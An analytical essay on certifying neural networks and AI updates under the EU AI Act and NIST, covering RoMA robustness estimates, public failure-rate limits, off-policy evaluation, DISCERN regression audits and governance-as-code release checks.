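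The case also covers only missed pedestrians. Braking hard for a shadow when a lorry is close behind is a failure too, and it needs its own test.

The risk budget is useful even without the statistics, because the developer has to list the conditions in which the brake might fail and estimate how common each one is. An engineer who disagrees can then dispute a specific estimate instead of the whole safety argument.

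### The comparison with exact counts

As evidence that RoMA is accurate, Levy and Perl report that its estimates were within 1% of exact results on 300-neuron networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but the original experiment produced no exact results for these networks. In that experiment, reported in *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that keeps dividing the possible inputs into smaller regions until it can classify each as safe or unsafe. Exact Count ran out of time after 24 hours on all five ACAS Xu networks.

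The exact method did finish on six small artificial networks, and RoMA's estimate was within one percentage point of the exact figure each time. The two largest errors both made a network look safer than it was. RoMA gave 45.56% robustness where the exact figure was 44.56%, and 90.36% where it was 89.40%. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, which is fast for that level of accuracy.

However, the true failure rates of those six networks ranged from about 11% to 95%, far higher than any carmaker would accept in a brake. An error of one percentage point is ten million times the limit in the braking case. The comparison supports using RoMA to find a network's weak spots or to choose between two networks, but it provides no evidence about failures that happen once in a million or a billion trials.

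The same paper tested two language models that classify the sentiment of a sentence, using typing errors as the alterations. Failures were again common enough to count. The scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation, but RoMA's estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were close to the exact figures of 94.61% and 93.84%. Levy and Perl rightly say that the formal guarantee is lost when the scores are not normally distributed, however good the estimate.

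### What the certificate would show under Articles 9 and 15

Levy and Perl want an authority to set the failure limit. Under the AI Act, the provider sets it first, and no authority has to choose a number before the test. Article 9, in the European Commission's text, requires the measures in the provider's risk management system to leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable". Levy and Perl mistakenly write that Article 9 binds deployers.

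Stage One fits Article 9's rule that the threshold must be set before the test. A provider could voluntarily adopt the two-stage method with its own limit, much as companies choose thresholds for automatic checks before a release. It would then have good evidence that it set the limit before testing. The risk budget also fits well, because Article 9 covers both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall risk.

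Even if the system passes, Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design. For example, the provider may have to fit a cheap lens cover if it would halve the failures caused by scratches. The failure limit does not account for the severity of harm, which is part of the Act's definition of risk. Missing a pedestrian at 60 km/h is much worse than at 10 km/h, but each counts as one failure.

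Article 15 of the EU AI Act separates two kinds of robustness that a reader of the certificate could easily confuse. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. RoMA provides relevant evidence for this because it simulates random disturbances such as scratches and disrupted communications. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against people who try to manipulate the system, and RoMA excludes malicious attacks by design.

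The RoMA papers add to the confusion by using "adversarial input" for any slightly altered input that causes a mistake, even if the alteration was random, whereas Article 15 uses "adversarial examples" for inputs that someone designed to cause one. If one jacket pattern in a billion hides its wearer from the network, an attacker will search for that pattern rather than pick one at random, so a failure rate of one in a billion offers no protection. A RoMA certificate of "adversarial robustness" should therefore not count as evidence for paragraph 5.

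Other parts of Article 15 also require judgement. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds and the thoroughness of robustness tests as questions that must be assessed in context. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions themselves. But one paragraph of Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, and a better-validated version of RoMA could be a candidate.

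An average over all pedestrians can also hide a high failure rate for one group. Suppose 1% of the test photographs show children, and the network misses 5% of the children and 0.01% of everyone else. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.06%, so the brake would meet a limit of 0.1%. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, and this average would not help them do so.

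gRoMA reports each category separately, which helps if the tester makes children a category. The original RoMA experiment shows why that matters: random changes caused confident mistakes almost five times as often for cats as for trucks. The risk budget has the opposite effect, because it gives rare conditions little weight. With a limit of one in a million, a brake could fail every time in a condition that occurs in one ten-millionth of driving and still use only a tenth of its budget.

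The certificate fits NIST's framework more easily. An organisation could use the failure limit as its risk tolerance under Measure 2.6, and the operating domain would help it document how far the results apply, which is part of Measure 2.5. But NIST leaves the tolerance to each organisation and does not oblige any of them to set one, although Levy and Perl write that NIST "requires" this.

### Why the AI Act does not directly cover the brake

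Articles 9 and 15 don't apply directly to an emergency brake in an ordinary new car, for the same reason they don't apply directly to the Scania truck's attack detector. In the EU, an authority must approve cars and their components against safety and environmental rules before they go on sale. *AI Act and the Auto Sector*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that this type approval system rests on two EU regulations. Both are in Section B of the AI Act's *Annex I*.

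Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. The main ones are the rule for classifying them, a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and the final provisions. Under Article 109, one of the final provisions, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" in certain future vehicle safety rules.

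A carmaker therefore has no AI Act conformity assessment for the brake in which to use Levy and Perl's certificate. The certificate might support an application for type approval if the vehicle rules allowed it. Their method suits type approval better than it suits most of the AI Act, because an authority already decides whether to approve the car before it goes on sale.

### The case for a public threshold

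Levy and Perl's best argument is that, without a public limit, engineers make the value judgement about what failure rate to accept. Every braking system will miss some pedestrians, so somebody accepts a failure rate whether or not anyone writes it down. Engineers do so when they set the network's confidence threshold for braking, and the people who might be run over never learn what the engineers chose.

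A public limit on the failure rate would let regulators, carmakers and road users argue about the number before anyone knew which products would pass. Levy and Perl compare such a limit to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Setting an explicit failure rate would be more honest, and the authority could revise it as technology or public opinion changed.

A limit would also make claims easier to compare and disprove. Buyers can compare the results of two carmakers that test against the same limit and operating domain. An authority can repeat the test on the finished product without the carmaker's source code, and again after each software update. It can't run a similar test on a policy document or the name of a responsible manager. Levy and Perl also want to move responsibility to the developer from drivers and operators, who often can't judge the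 system they are supervising.

Such a process would also relieve Europe's standards bodies of deciding how many failures the public should accept. A public authority could decide that and leave the measurements to the standards bodies' experts.

Aviation shows that an industry can work with numerical limits. Its guidelines set a maximum failure probability for each aircraft function based on how critical the function is. For flight control, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Jet engines sometimes fail, and manufacturers use the measured failure rate to show that the aircraft as a whole is still safe. Experts developed these limits over decades, and a manufacturer can't relax a limit just because its new product doesn't meet it.

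The comparison is weaker for neural networks than Levy and Perl suggest. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, which is too long for test flights. The limit applies to a function of the whole aircraft, while confidence in the software comes largely from DO-178, a standard for developing airborne software in documented, traceable steps. A network's behaviour comes from training, so engineers can't trace it line by line to a requirement. Levy and Perl hope that a sampling test can replace that process, but aviation has never relied on sampling alone to reach 10⁻⁹.

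Levy and Perl also cite aviation's record of no commercial crashes caused by a failure of software developed under DO-178. That record counts only failures in which software departs from its specification. It therefore leaves out the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor largely as its designers had intended. An automatic braking system could likewise pass every test for glare and scratches and still fail in a snowstorm if nobody had included snowstorms in its operating domain. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that detects such conditions while the car is moving and triggers a safe manoeuvre, but developers would also need evidence that the monitor works.

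Backup systems, as used in aviation, offer a more realistic way to reach a very low failure rate. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 100,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in ten billion. A carmaker could support the camera's miss rate with 300,000 independent trials without a failure, some of which might come from operating records. Independence would be harder to prove, since heavy rain could affect both sensors.

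EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal to 10 November 2025, and the comment period lasted three months. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal is meant to prepare for AI that assists people or works with them in a team.

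EASA's summary of its first regulatory proposal on AI mentions no maximum failure rate for neural networks, so even aviation, the industry that Levy and Perl take as their model, has yet to show how its 10⁻⁹ limit would apply to one. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal was due in 2026, but at the end of May the latest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* was about aerodromes.

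### Why one number is not enough for harms to rights

*Bounding the Black Box* opens with examples from loans, criminal investigations and braking, which suggests that the same certificate could serve all three. The certificate suits braking best, because people can usually agree afterwards whether the car stopped for the pedestrian, while they may disagree about whether a lender treated an applicant fairly.

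RoMA also measures whether a decision stays the same when the input changes slightly, not whether the decision is fair. A lending model that rejects everyone from one district is perfectly stable if small changes to the applications never alter the result. gRoMA discards incorrect decisions, but it relies on labels to identify them. If those labels come from loan officers who avoided the same district, the tool will keep the unfair rejections and give them high scores. Levy and Perl say their method doesn't address fairness or explainability.

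A single limit on errors also doesn't account for whom they harm. The loan company's average, for example, didn't show that it wrongly rejected many applicants under 25. Such differences matter in discrimination law, and accurate decisions about older people don't help a young applicant. An authority could set a limit for each group, but it would have to choose the groups, and dividing people into small groups would require much more data. The 3/n rule applies to each group separately, so a bound of 1% needs about 300 error-free cases from each.

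Some rights, such as the right to an explanation or a human review, apply even when the decision was correct. A company can count how often it fails to provide one, but each failure is still a breach, and a low failure rate is no defence against the person concerned. Combining these breaches with wrong rejections and privacy violations in one figure would require weighting them against each other, and there is no engineering method for choosing the weights.

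Supporters of numerical limits can fairly reply that without a set limit, errors still happen and the lender decides how many are acceptable, probably without telling anyone. That is a good reason to require published error rates and upper limits for each affected group. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an article on proportionality, calls for further guidance under the Act, which could include such limits. They would work best as minimum conditions, so a lender that met them all would still have to explain rejections and correct wrong ones.

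## Certifying a changed model from logged decisions

When the loan company retrains its model in March, it needs a new failure bound, but it would rather not measure the new version's errors by letting it reject applicants. The company can sometimes use records of the old version's decisions to bound the new version's harm before the new version makes any decisions. Whether this works depends mostly on which decisions the old version made and what the company recorded.

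### Reweighting the old records

Suppose the loan company also has a system that reminds customers about missed payments. It sends an email with probability 0.9 and places a phone call with probability 0.1, and the company logs each choice and whether the customer complained within a month. The company now wants to reverse the two probabilities because calls bring in more money. It needs to know how many complaints to expect. (This example is invented too.)

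Off-policy evaluation can estimate the number from the existing log. A policy, in this field, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and the method evaluates one policy on records that another policy produced. It multiplies each recorded outcome by a weight, which is the new probability of the action taken divided by the old one:

estimated harm = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ = π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

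Here xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action, and rᵢ is 1 if the customer complained and 0 otherwise. An email gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. A call gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, because the new version would call nine times as often.

If the log holds 9,000 emails with 90 complaints and 1,000 calls with 30, the new version's estimated complaint rate is (90 × 0.11 + 30 × 9) / 10,000 ≈ 2.8%, up from 1.2% under the old version. The 30 complaints about calls account for nearly all of that estimate. The mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.11² + 0.1 × 9² ≈ 8.1, so the 10,000 records are only about as informative as 10,000 / 8.1 ≈ 1,230 reminders sent by the new version.

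A certificate needs an upper bound as well as an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound here because the weighted outcomes range from 0 to 9, which increases the margin to 11 percentage points. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses an inequality that accounts for how much the weighted outcomes vary. This reduces the margin to about 2.1 points, and the company can state with 95% confidence that at most 4.9% of reminders would lead to a complaint.

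Other methods reduce the margin further. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records usually makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a bound for this estimate that was tighter than its main competitors on synthetic and real data. The approach in *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) needs far less data, but its bounds are only approximate, and a certificate based on them should include that caveat.

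None of this helps much when a system takes many steps. The weights for a sequence of decisions multiply, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. If the reminder system made ten such choices in a row for each customer, the mean squared weight would be about 8.1¹⁰, which is more than a billion, and the 10,000 records would be practically useless. This method is therefore a poor fit for an AI agent that takes dozens of actions per task, unless the new version behaves almost exactly like the old one.

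If the old system never called anyone, its log cannot be used to bound the harm from calls. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) derives a general limit on accuracy from the probability that certain actions never appear in the data. A system that calls one customer in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of producing a log of 10,000 reminders without any calls. Any method applied to such a log gives the same answer whether calls are harmless or disastrous.

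Many deployed models have this problem by design. A loan model with a fixed cut-off rejects everyone below it, so the log contains no repayments from them. The trial in which the company lent to 100 of 2,000 rejected applicants would fix this, because it gave each of them a 5% chance of a loan. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) shows how to choose such probabilities to make later estimates as precise as possible while keeping the expected reward above a set share of the current system's.

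The company must also know how likely the old model was to make each logged decision. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) lists this as a requirement of the usual estimators and proposes a method that works without it. The simplest solution is to log the probability with each decision. Article 12 of the AI Act does not require this, so a log could satisfy the article and still lack the probabilities that the usual estimators need to evaluate the next version.

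### Algorithms that can return no solution

In 2019 Thomas and colleagues published a framework that builds such bounds into the training of a model. They called the algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user states a constraint and a confidence level 1 − δ, and the algorithm must satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns, and g is positive if that solution breaks the constraint. A typical Seldonian algorithm uses part of the data to find a promising candidate and the rest to test it. If no candidate passes, it returns "No Solution Found".

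Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that at most 4% of reminders lead to a complaint, and sets aside 10,000 records with the figures above for the test. The version that calls 90% of customers has an estimated complaint rate of 2.8%, but it fails because its upper bound is 4.9%. A version that calls half of customers has an estimated rate of 2% and an upper bound of about 3.2%, so the algorithm could return it instead. With 40,000 records in the same proportions, the first version's upper bound would fall to about 3.7%, and it would also pass.

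A useless algorithm can easily satisfy the guarantee. According to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early account of the framework, an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" counts as Seldonian. The paper suggests reverting to an existing baseline when the algorithm finds nothing, but does not assume that the baseline meets the constraint. If the old reminder system drew complaints from 6% of customers, the company would be reverting to a system that exceeds its own limit.

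Researchers have since extended the approach to user-defined fairness constraints. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate an existing one trained by someone else's algorithm. This limitation matters to any company that buys its model from a vendor and receives the vendor's updates.

### Labelling only where two versions disagree

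Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proposes DISCERN, a test for updates from any source. The new version runs alongside the old one on live cases, but only the old version's answers take effect. DISCERN measures how much worse the new version is, using as few labels as possible. A label is the correct answer for a case, and a person usually has to look at the case to provide it.

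DISCERN relies on a simple fact. Where both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference between their error rates. If Δ is the new error rate minus the old one and ρ is the share of cases on which the versions disagree, then

|Δ| ≤ ρ.

If two versions of the loan model disagree on 0.4% of applications, their error rates differ by at most 0.4 percentage points, whatever the correct answers are. If the company tolerates a one-point increase in the error rate, it can certify this update without labels once it has seen enough applications to be confident that the disagreement rate ρ is below 1%.

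If the versions disagree more often, DISCERN labels a random sample of the disagreements and weights each label by one over its chance of selection, much as off-policy evaluation does. It then issues a verdict of "safe", meaning that Δ is below the tolerance ε, or "regression", meaning that Δ is above zero. An update judged "safe" may still be worse than the version it replaces. If the tolerance is one point, an update that is half a point worse could correctly receive either verdict.

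A tester who checks an ordinary 95% confidence interval every morning and stops at the first favourable result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. DISCERN instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals built to hold at all times simultaneously. Under Balachandran's main validity theorem, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the intervals for ρ and Δ always contain the true values and that DISCERN therefore never issues a false verdict, no matter when the tester stops. The theorem requires that cases be drawn independently from a stable population and that the decision to label a case not depend on its outcome. A company that sends applications for review after a customer complains would break the second condition.

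The paper also proves a minimum number of labels for any such test. Suppose the versions disagree on 5% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point. The update is harmless if the new version is wrong in half of the disagreements, but makes the model one point worse overall if it is wrong in 60% of them. Telling these apart is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, and only labelled disagreements count as tosses. A tester who compares the versions first and labels only disagreements needs a number of labels that grows as ρ²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where ρ is the disagreement rate and ε is the tolerance. A tester who skips the comparison finds a disagreement only about once in 20 labels, and needs a number that grows as ρ/ε². At 95% confidence, the theoretical minimums in this example are 13 and 265 labels on average, though DISCERN uses many more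 than its minimum in practice.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 715 pairs of image, text and document classifiers and on 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The data already had labels, so the true difference between the two models in each pair was known. The table shows the results for the classifiers.

| What the experiment measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs in which the interval ever excluded the true difference | 1 of 4,290 (the design allows 5%) |
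| Alarms within 5,000 cases for updates that were at least two points worse | 651 of 660 |
| False alarms for updates that were no worse | 0 of 2,406 |
| Updates within a one-point tolerance certified without labels | 56% of 1,672 runs |
| Median labels for updates within that tolerance on which the versions disagreed in more than 1% of cases | 327, against 2,906 when labelling every case |

One update halved the rank of the classifier's weights, a way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. The update lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points, and DISCERN flagged it. An engineer might expect this change to be as harmless as rounding the weights, which barely changed any answers.

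The figure of 56% is probably too optimistic for a company that retrains more than the last layer of its models. Most updates in the main experiment retrained only the last layer of a classifier, which left its answers almost unchanged. The fine-tuned language models gave different answers than before in up to 31% of cases. The experiments confirm the rate ρ²/ε² less directly than the paper's summary suggests. The number of labels rose linearly with ρ, not with its square, and halving the tolerance from two points to one raised the median from 600 to 1,015 instead of quadrupling it. The paper attributes this to a lower-order term that dominates at these sample sizes.

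Each audit produces an evidence record with the tolerance, the confidence level, the final intervals, the verdict, the stopping time, the number of labels and how DISCERN chose them, and the results for each group of cases. A third party can recompute the verdict from the logged values, which catches arithmetic mistakes and later changes to the tolerance. Recomputing the verdict doesn't show that the labels were right or that the company included every case, and the latter can only be checked against a complete log.

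Balachandran writes in the introduction that the record "serves directly" as evidence for Articles 12 and 72 of the AI Act. In a later section, Balachandran presents the connection more cautiously, "as motivation rather than a compliance claim", and leaves the legal assessment to others. Anyone who cites the paper in a crosswalk should use the later wording.

### When the records mislead

The outcomes a company most needs may be missing from its log. Suppose the old and new loan models disagree on 1,000 of 20,000 applications. The old model approved 600 that the new one would reject, and the log records that 450 of these borrowers repaid and 150 did not. The new model makes 300 more mistakes than the old one on these 600 applications. The old model rejected the other 400, so nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. If all of them would have, the new model makes 100 fewer mistakes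 overall, and if none would have, it makes 700 more. The change in the error rate is between −0.5 and +3.5 percentage points, and more records of the same kind would not show where in that range it falls.

The company could ask loan officers to judge the 400 files, but it would again be measuring agreement with the officers. If the officers can see the old model's answer while they label, they may also lean towards it, which would make every new version look worse.

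When the population also changes over time, there is no single difference to certify. Balachandran reports that the 95% interval from the standard version of DISCERN, measured against a moving average, was wrong at some point in 6.4% of runs with gradual change and 15.9% of runs with sudden bursts. Restarting the interval every 2,000 cases reduced the errors to 0.01% of windows with gradual change and 6.5% of windows with sudden bursts, but each result then covers only a short period. Neither DISCERN nor off-policy evaluation can show how a model will treat next year's applicants if a recession makes them different from this year's.

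Sometimes the system itself causes the change. The complaint rate for calls dates from when the company called one customer in ten. If it calls nine in ten, its call centre will have nine times as much work, may ring late in the evening and will probably annoy more people. Off-policy evaluation assumes that a call has the same effect however many other customers get one. A loan model retrained only on borrowers whom earlier versions approved has a similar problem, because it never learns about the good applicants those versions rejected.

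### Planned changes and substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, so a provider would like to show that an update isn't one. Under Articles 3(23) and 43(4), an update is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies these rules to a system that ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the paper's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in being able to update AI systems easily. The last column of the table adds what a certificate like DISCERN's could contribute.

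| Change | Is it substantial, according to CERRE? | What a no-regression certificate could add |
|---|---|---|
| The shop also uses the system for internal promotions, with staff records and video analysis | Probably, unless the first assessment covered it | Very little, because the purpose has changed |
| The shop uses it for all its job openings | Unclear | Evidence only if the test includes applicants for the new jobs |
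| The shop retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear, since performance may shift between demographic groups | Evidence on accuracy, including for each group |
| The shop adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Unclear, since risks can shift without new code or data | Evidence on accuracy, if the test treats the new settings as a new version |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it | Evidence on accuracy, but not on resistance to attack |

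If the shop itself makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

A certificate is most useful when the provider has planned for it. In its first assessment, the loan company could document that it will retrain the model each month on new applications of the same kind, without changing the inputs or the cut-off. It could add that it will release a new version only if wrong rejections have risen by less than a stated amount, overall and among applicants under 25, and otherwise keep the old one. A certificate for the March update would then be good evidence that the company kept to its plan. A plan for "regular improvements" alone would probably be too vague for the changes to count as determined in advance.

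Without such a plan, the certificate is weaker evidence. It can support an argument that the update did not affect accuracy, but compliance also covers robustness, cybersecurity, transparency and human oversight, which DISCERN does not test. If the change is substantial, the certificate may still save some work because, as CERRE notes, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

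CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime and asks the AI Office to list which changes count as substantial modifications and which do not. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments. Until it publishes them, providers have to decide for themselves which changes count.

### Monitoring after sale

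Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems so that they can evaluate whether the systems meet the Act's requirements throughout their life. The technical documentation includes the written monitoring plan. The original article, reproduced on SpringLex, set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for a binding template for the plan. The European Union's 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months to adapt their plans before their duties begin.

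The timetable for products is less certain. The more natural reading is that Article 72 applies to products under Section A of Annex I only from 2 August 2028, when they begin to count as high-risk, but Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists it as applying to them since 2 August 2026.

DISCERN's records would serve in a monitoring plan as evidence about accuracy at each update. They would not be enough on their own, because DISCERN only compares two versions, and a model that nobody updates can also get worse as its applicants change. The provider also needs data from its customers. A vendor that sells the loan model to 40 banks can't run two versions side by side on the banks' applications unless the banks cooperate.

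Article 72 also requires the provider to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates surgical risk and a second uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it under a planned change, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may now work less well because their maker tested them against the old estimates. A no-regression certificate for the first system would be correct, but it would not reveal this problem.

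In NIST's framework, these certificates belong mainly to the Manage function. Manage 4.1 covers plans for monitoring after deployment, including how the organisation handles changes, and Manage 4.2 covers measurable improvements in updates. A "safe" verdict can inform the decision to release a version, and a "regression" verdict can trigger a return to the previous one. Manage 3.2, on monitoring pre-trained models, is relevant when a vendor replaces the underlying model.

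### No worse than before

Comparing a new version with the old one doesn't show whether the old one was acceptable. In the lending trial, the loan company's model rejected about 4% of acceptable applicants, twice the company's limit. A new version with the same error rate would still pass a no-regression test.

To get an absolute bound on the new version's error rate, the company has to add its bound on the old version's rate to its bound on the increase. Suppose it has shown with 97.5% confidence that the old version wrongly rejects at most 1.9% of acceptable applicants, and with 97.5% confidence that the update raises this rate by less than 0.5 percentage points. It can then state with 95% confidence that the new rate is below 2.4%, but that bound is too high to show that the new version meets the company's 2% limit. To show that, it would need a tolerance of 0.1 points, which could take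 up to 25 times as many labels by the ρ²/ε² rule.

Small losses also accumulate. Twelve monthly updates that each add 0.4 points to the error rate would all pass an audit with a tolerance of half a point, but together they would add 4.8 points. Balachandran proves that a company can run any number of audits while keeping the chance of even one false verdict below a fixed limit, and concludes that this rules out a gradual decline. But in this example the error rate rises even though every verdict is true.

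CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra burden. A provider can do much of this voluntarily by comparing each new version with both the previous version and the one in its first conformity assessment. To do this, it would have to keep the original model working for as long as it sells the product.

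## AI Act duties written as automatic checks before release

Software teams usually run automatic tests each time someone changes a program, and a failed test can block the release. The loan company could test each retrained model this way. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) applies the idea to most of the law on high-risk systems, turning Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail criteria.

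They write about generative systems, such as chatbots, which produce free text instead of a score or category. They also write that the high-risk duties take full effect on 2 August 2026, but the Act's 2026 amendment postponed them.

### How a rule becomes code

Policy code is a rule written in a language that a computer can apply. Paul and Nandy use Rego, the language of a program called Open Policy Agent. The program reads the rule and a file of facts about the system, then returns a pass or a fail. For example, a bank could use it to block any payment above €10,000 unless the file names two people who approved the payment.

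One of Paul and Nandy's rules, RR-2, covers chatbots that search a collection of documents before they answer. It compares the hash of the current document index with the hash from the last assessment. If the two differ, the rule requires a new assessment, even if nobody has changed the model.

The computer needs no judgement to apply this rule, because its author has already decided that any change to the index matters.

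The 43 criteria form six modules, which run at three points:

- While engineers build a new version, 7 criteria check where its data came from and 8 check the register of known risks.
- Before release, 9 criteria test resistance to attacks and 5 examine the output, mainly for bias.
- In operation, 7 criteria cover human oversight and 7 cover logging.

Each check produces a record labelled with the article and paragraph it concerns, so an auditor can find every record on Article 15. The checks added about 45 minutes to the release of one chatbot, and the attacks took 32 of those minutes.

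### Seven gaps between the Act and generative systems

Paul and Nandy asked whether an engineering team could implement each article as written for a system built on a large language model. They found seven gaps.

| Duty | Difficulty with generative systems | What the pipeline checks |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, data governance | The same question can get different answers | Records show which documents the system retrieved for each request |
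| Articles 11 and 53, training data | A firm that builds on another company's model does not control that model's training data | The supplier's summary exists, and the firm has documented its own data |
| Article 9, continuous risk management | Behaviour can change while the model stays the same | A new document index or prompt template triggers a review |
| Article 14, human oversight | The system acts faster than a person can follow | Irreversible actions wait for approval, and people review other actions later or by sample |
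| Article 15, robustness | The possible outputs are unlimited, so no error rate suggests itself | The share of attacks resisted reaches a declared threshold |
| Article 9, foreseeable risks | New abilities may appear only after training | Monthly tests look for new abilities |
| Article 10, bias | Free text has no single correct answer to score | Eight features of the text stay the same when the customer's details change |

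The list is incomplete because it includes only gaps that current open-source tools can check. It leaves out, for example, how to explain a partly random answer under Article 13. The use of Article 10 for varying answers is also doubtful, because that article governs the data sets for training, validation and testing. A record of each request fits Article 12 better.

The pipeline includes a useful measure of human oversight, which compares the reviewers' capacity with the length of their queue. If reviewers can read 300 answers a day and 500 arrive, the backlog grows by 200 a day and the oversight soon becomes nominal. Buscemi and colleagues' mapping lists seven activities for human oversight, all of them controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over. Neither approach shows whether the reviewers notice mistakes.

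Paul and Nandy illustrate the gap in continuous risk management with a hypothetical advisory chatbot that a firm assesses before release. Three weeks later, the firm rebuilds the chatbot's document index with updated files, and the rate of false answers rises from 4% to 9%. They argue that because the model is unchanged, the rebuild is not a substantial modification and no new assessment follows.

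The legal argument is too confident, because an unplanned change that more than doubles the false answers might well affect compliance and so count as a substantial modification. But somebody has to notice the increase before the law can matter, and a firm that tests only at launch would miss it.

RR-2 would detect that the index had changed, but not that the answers had got worse. A hash changes even when someone corrects a comma, so a firm that rebuilds its index every week would get an alarm every week. It would need a fixed set of test questions to tell a harmless rebuild from a damaging one.

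### Which documents a firm can take from its model supplier

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. A firm that builds a product on another company's model documents the parts it controls, such as the data it used for further training and the documents its system searches. An earlier abstract of *Governance-as-Code* said the law had a gap because nobody can document every item in the original model's training data. Paul and Nandy correct this in the full paper, since the Act does not require such documentation.

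The first rule in the data module, DL-1, therefore checks only that the supplier's summary exists and is machine-readable. This sensibly limits what the downstream firm must document, but its other duties remain. Paul and Nandy call this firm a "deployer", but if it builds a high-risk system on the model and sells that system under its own name, it is the system's provider under the Act and must show that the whole system meets Articles 9 to 15.

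A summary of training data helps little with that. It might list websites and books, but the loan company would need to know how often the model invents an interest rate. The European Union's 2026 amendment addresses this more directly. The new Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models.

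A related rule applies when a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Authorities can fine companies that break either rule. These rules are in the postponed part of the Act, but a firm signing a supply contract now would be wise to write these duties into it. DL-1 would pass even if the contract didn't mention failure modes.

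### From "appropriate levels" to a threshold

Paul and Nandy turn the "appropriate" level of robustness in Article 15 into a number:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop from that baseline the provider will accept. The floor comes from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard.

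Suppose the loan company runs an advice chatbot and has claimed that it resists 95% of the attacks in a test suite. With a tolerance of 3 points and a floor of 90%, the threshold is 92%. If the company had claimed 91%, subtracting the tolerance would give 88%, so the threshold would be the 90% floor. The rule checks that the measured share of attacks resisted reaches the threshold and that the threshold is not below the floor. The pipeline saves all the inputs with their sources.

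The formula gives providers a reason to claim less, because a lower baseline lowers the threshold until it reaches the floor. The choice of floor is therefore important, but no cited standard provides one for robustness. A general benchmark for language models would not show what share of attacks a lending chatbot should resist. The provider also chooses the attacks, and easy attacks produce a high score.

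The rule also doesn't account for chance. A chatbot whose true rate of resisting a certain kind of attack is 88% would pass a 90% threshold about one time in five on a test of 200 attacks. If it failed, the engineers could test it again with 200 new ones. Using a lower confidence bound, like the bounds in the earlier cases, would largely fix the problem of passing a single test by chance, but repeated attempts would need a separate correction.

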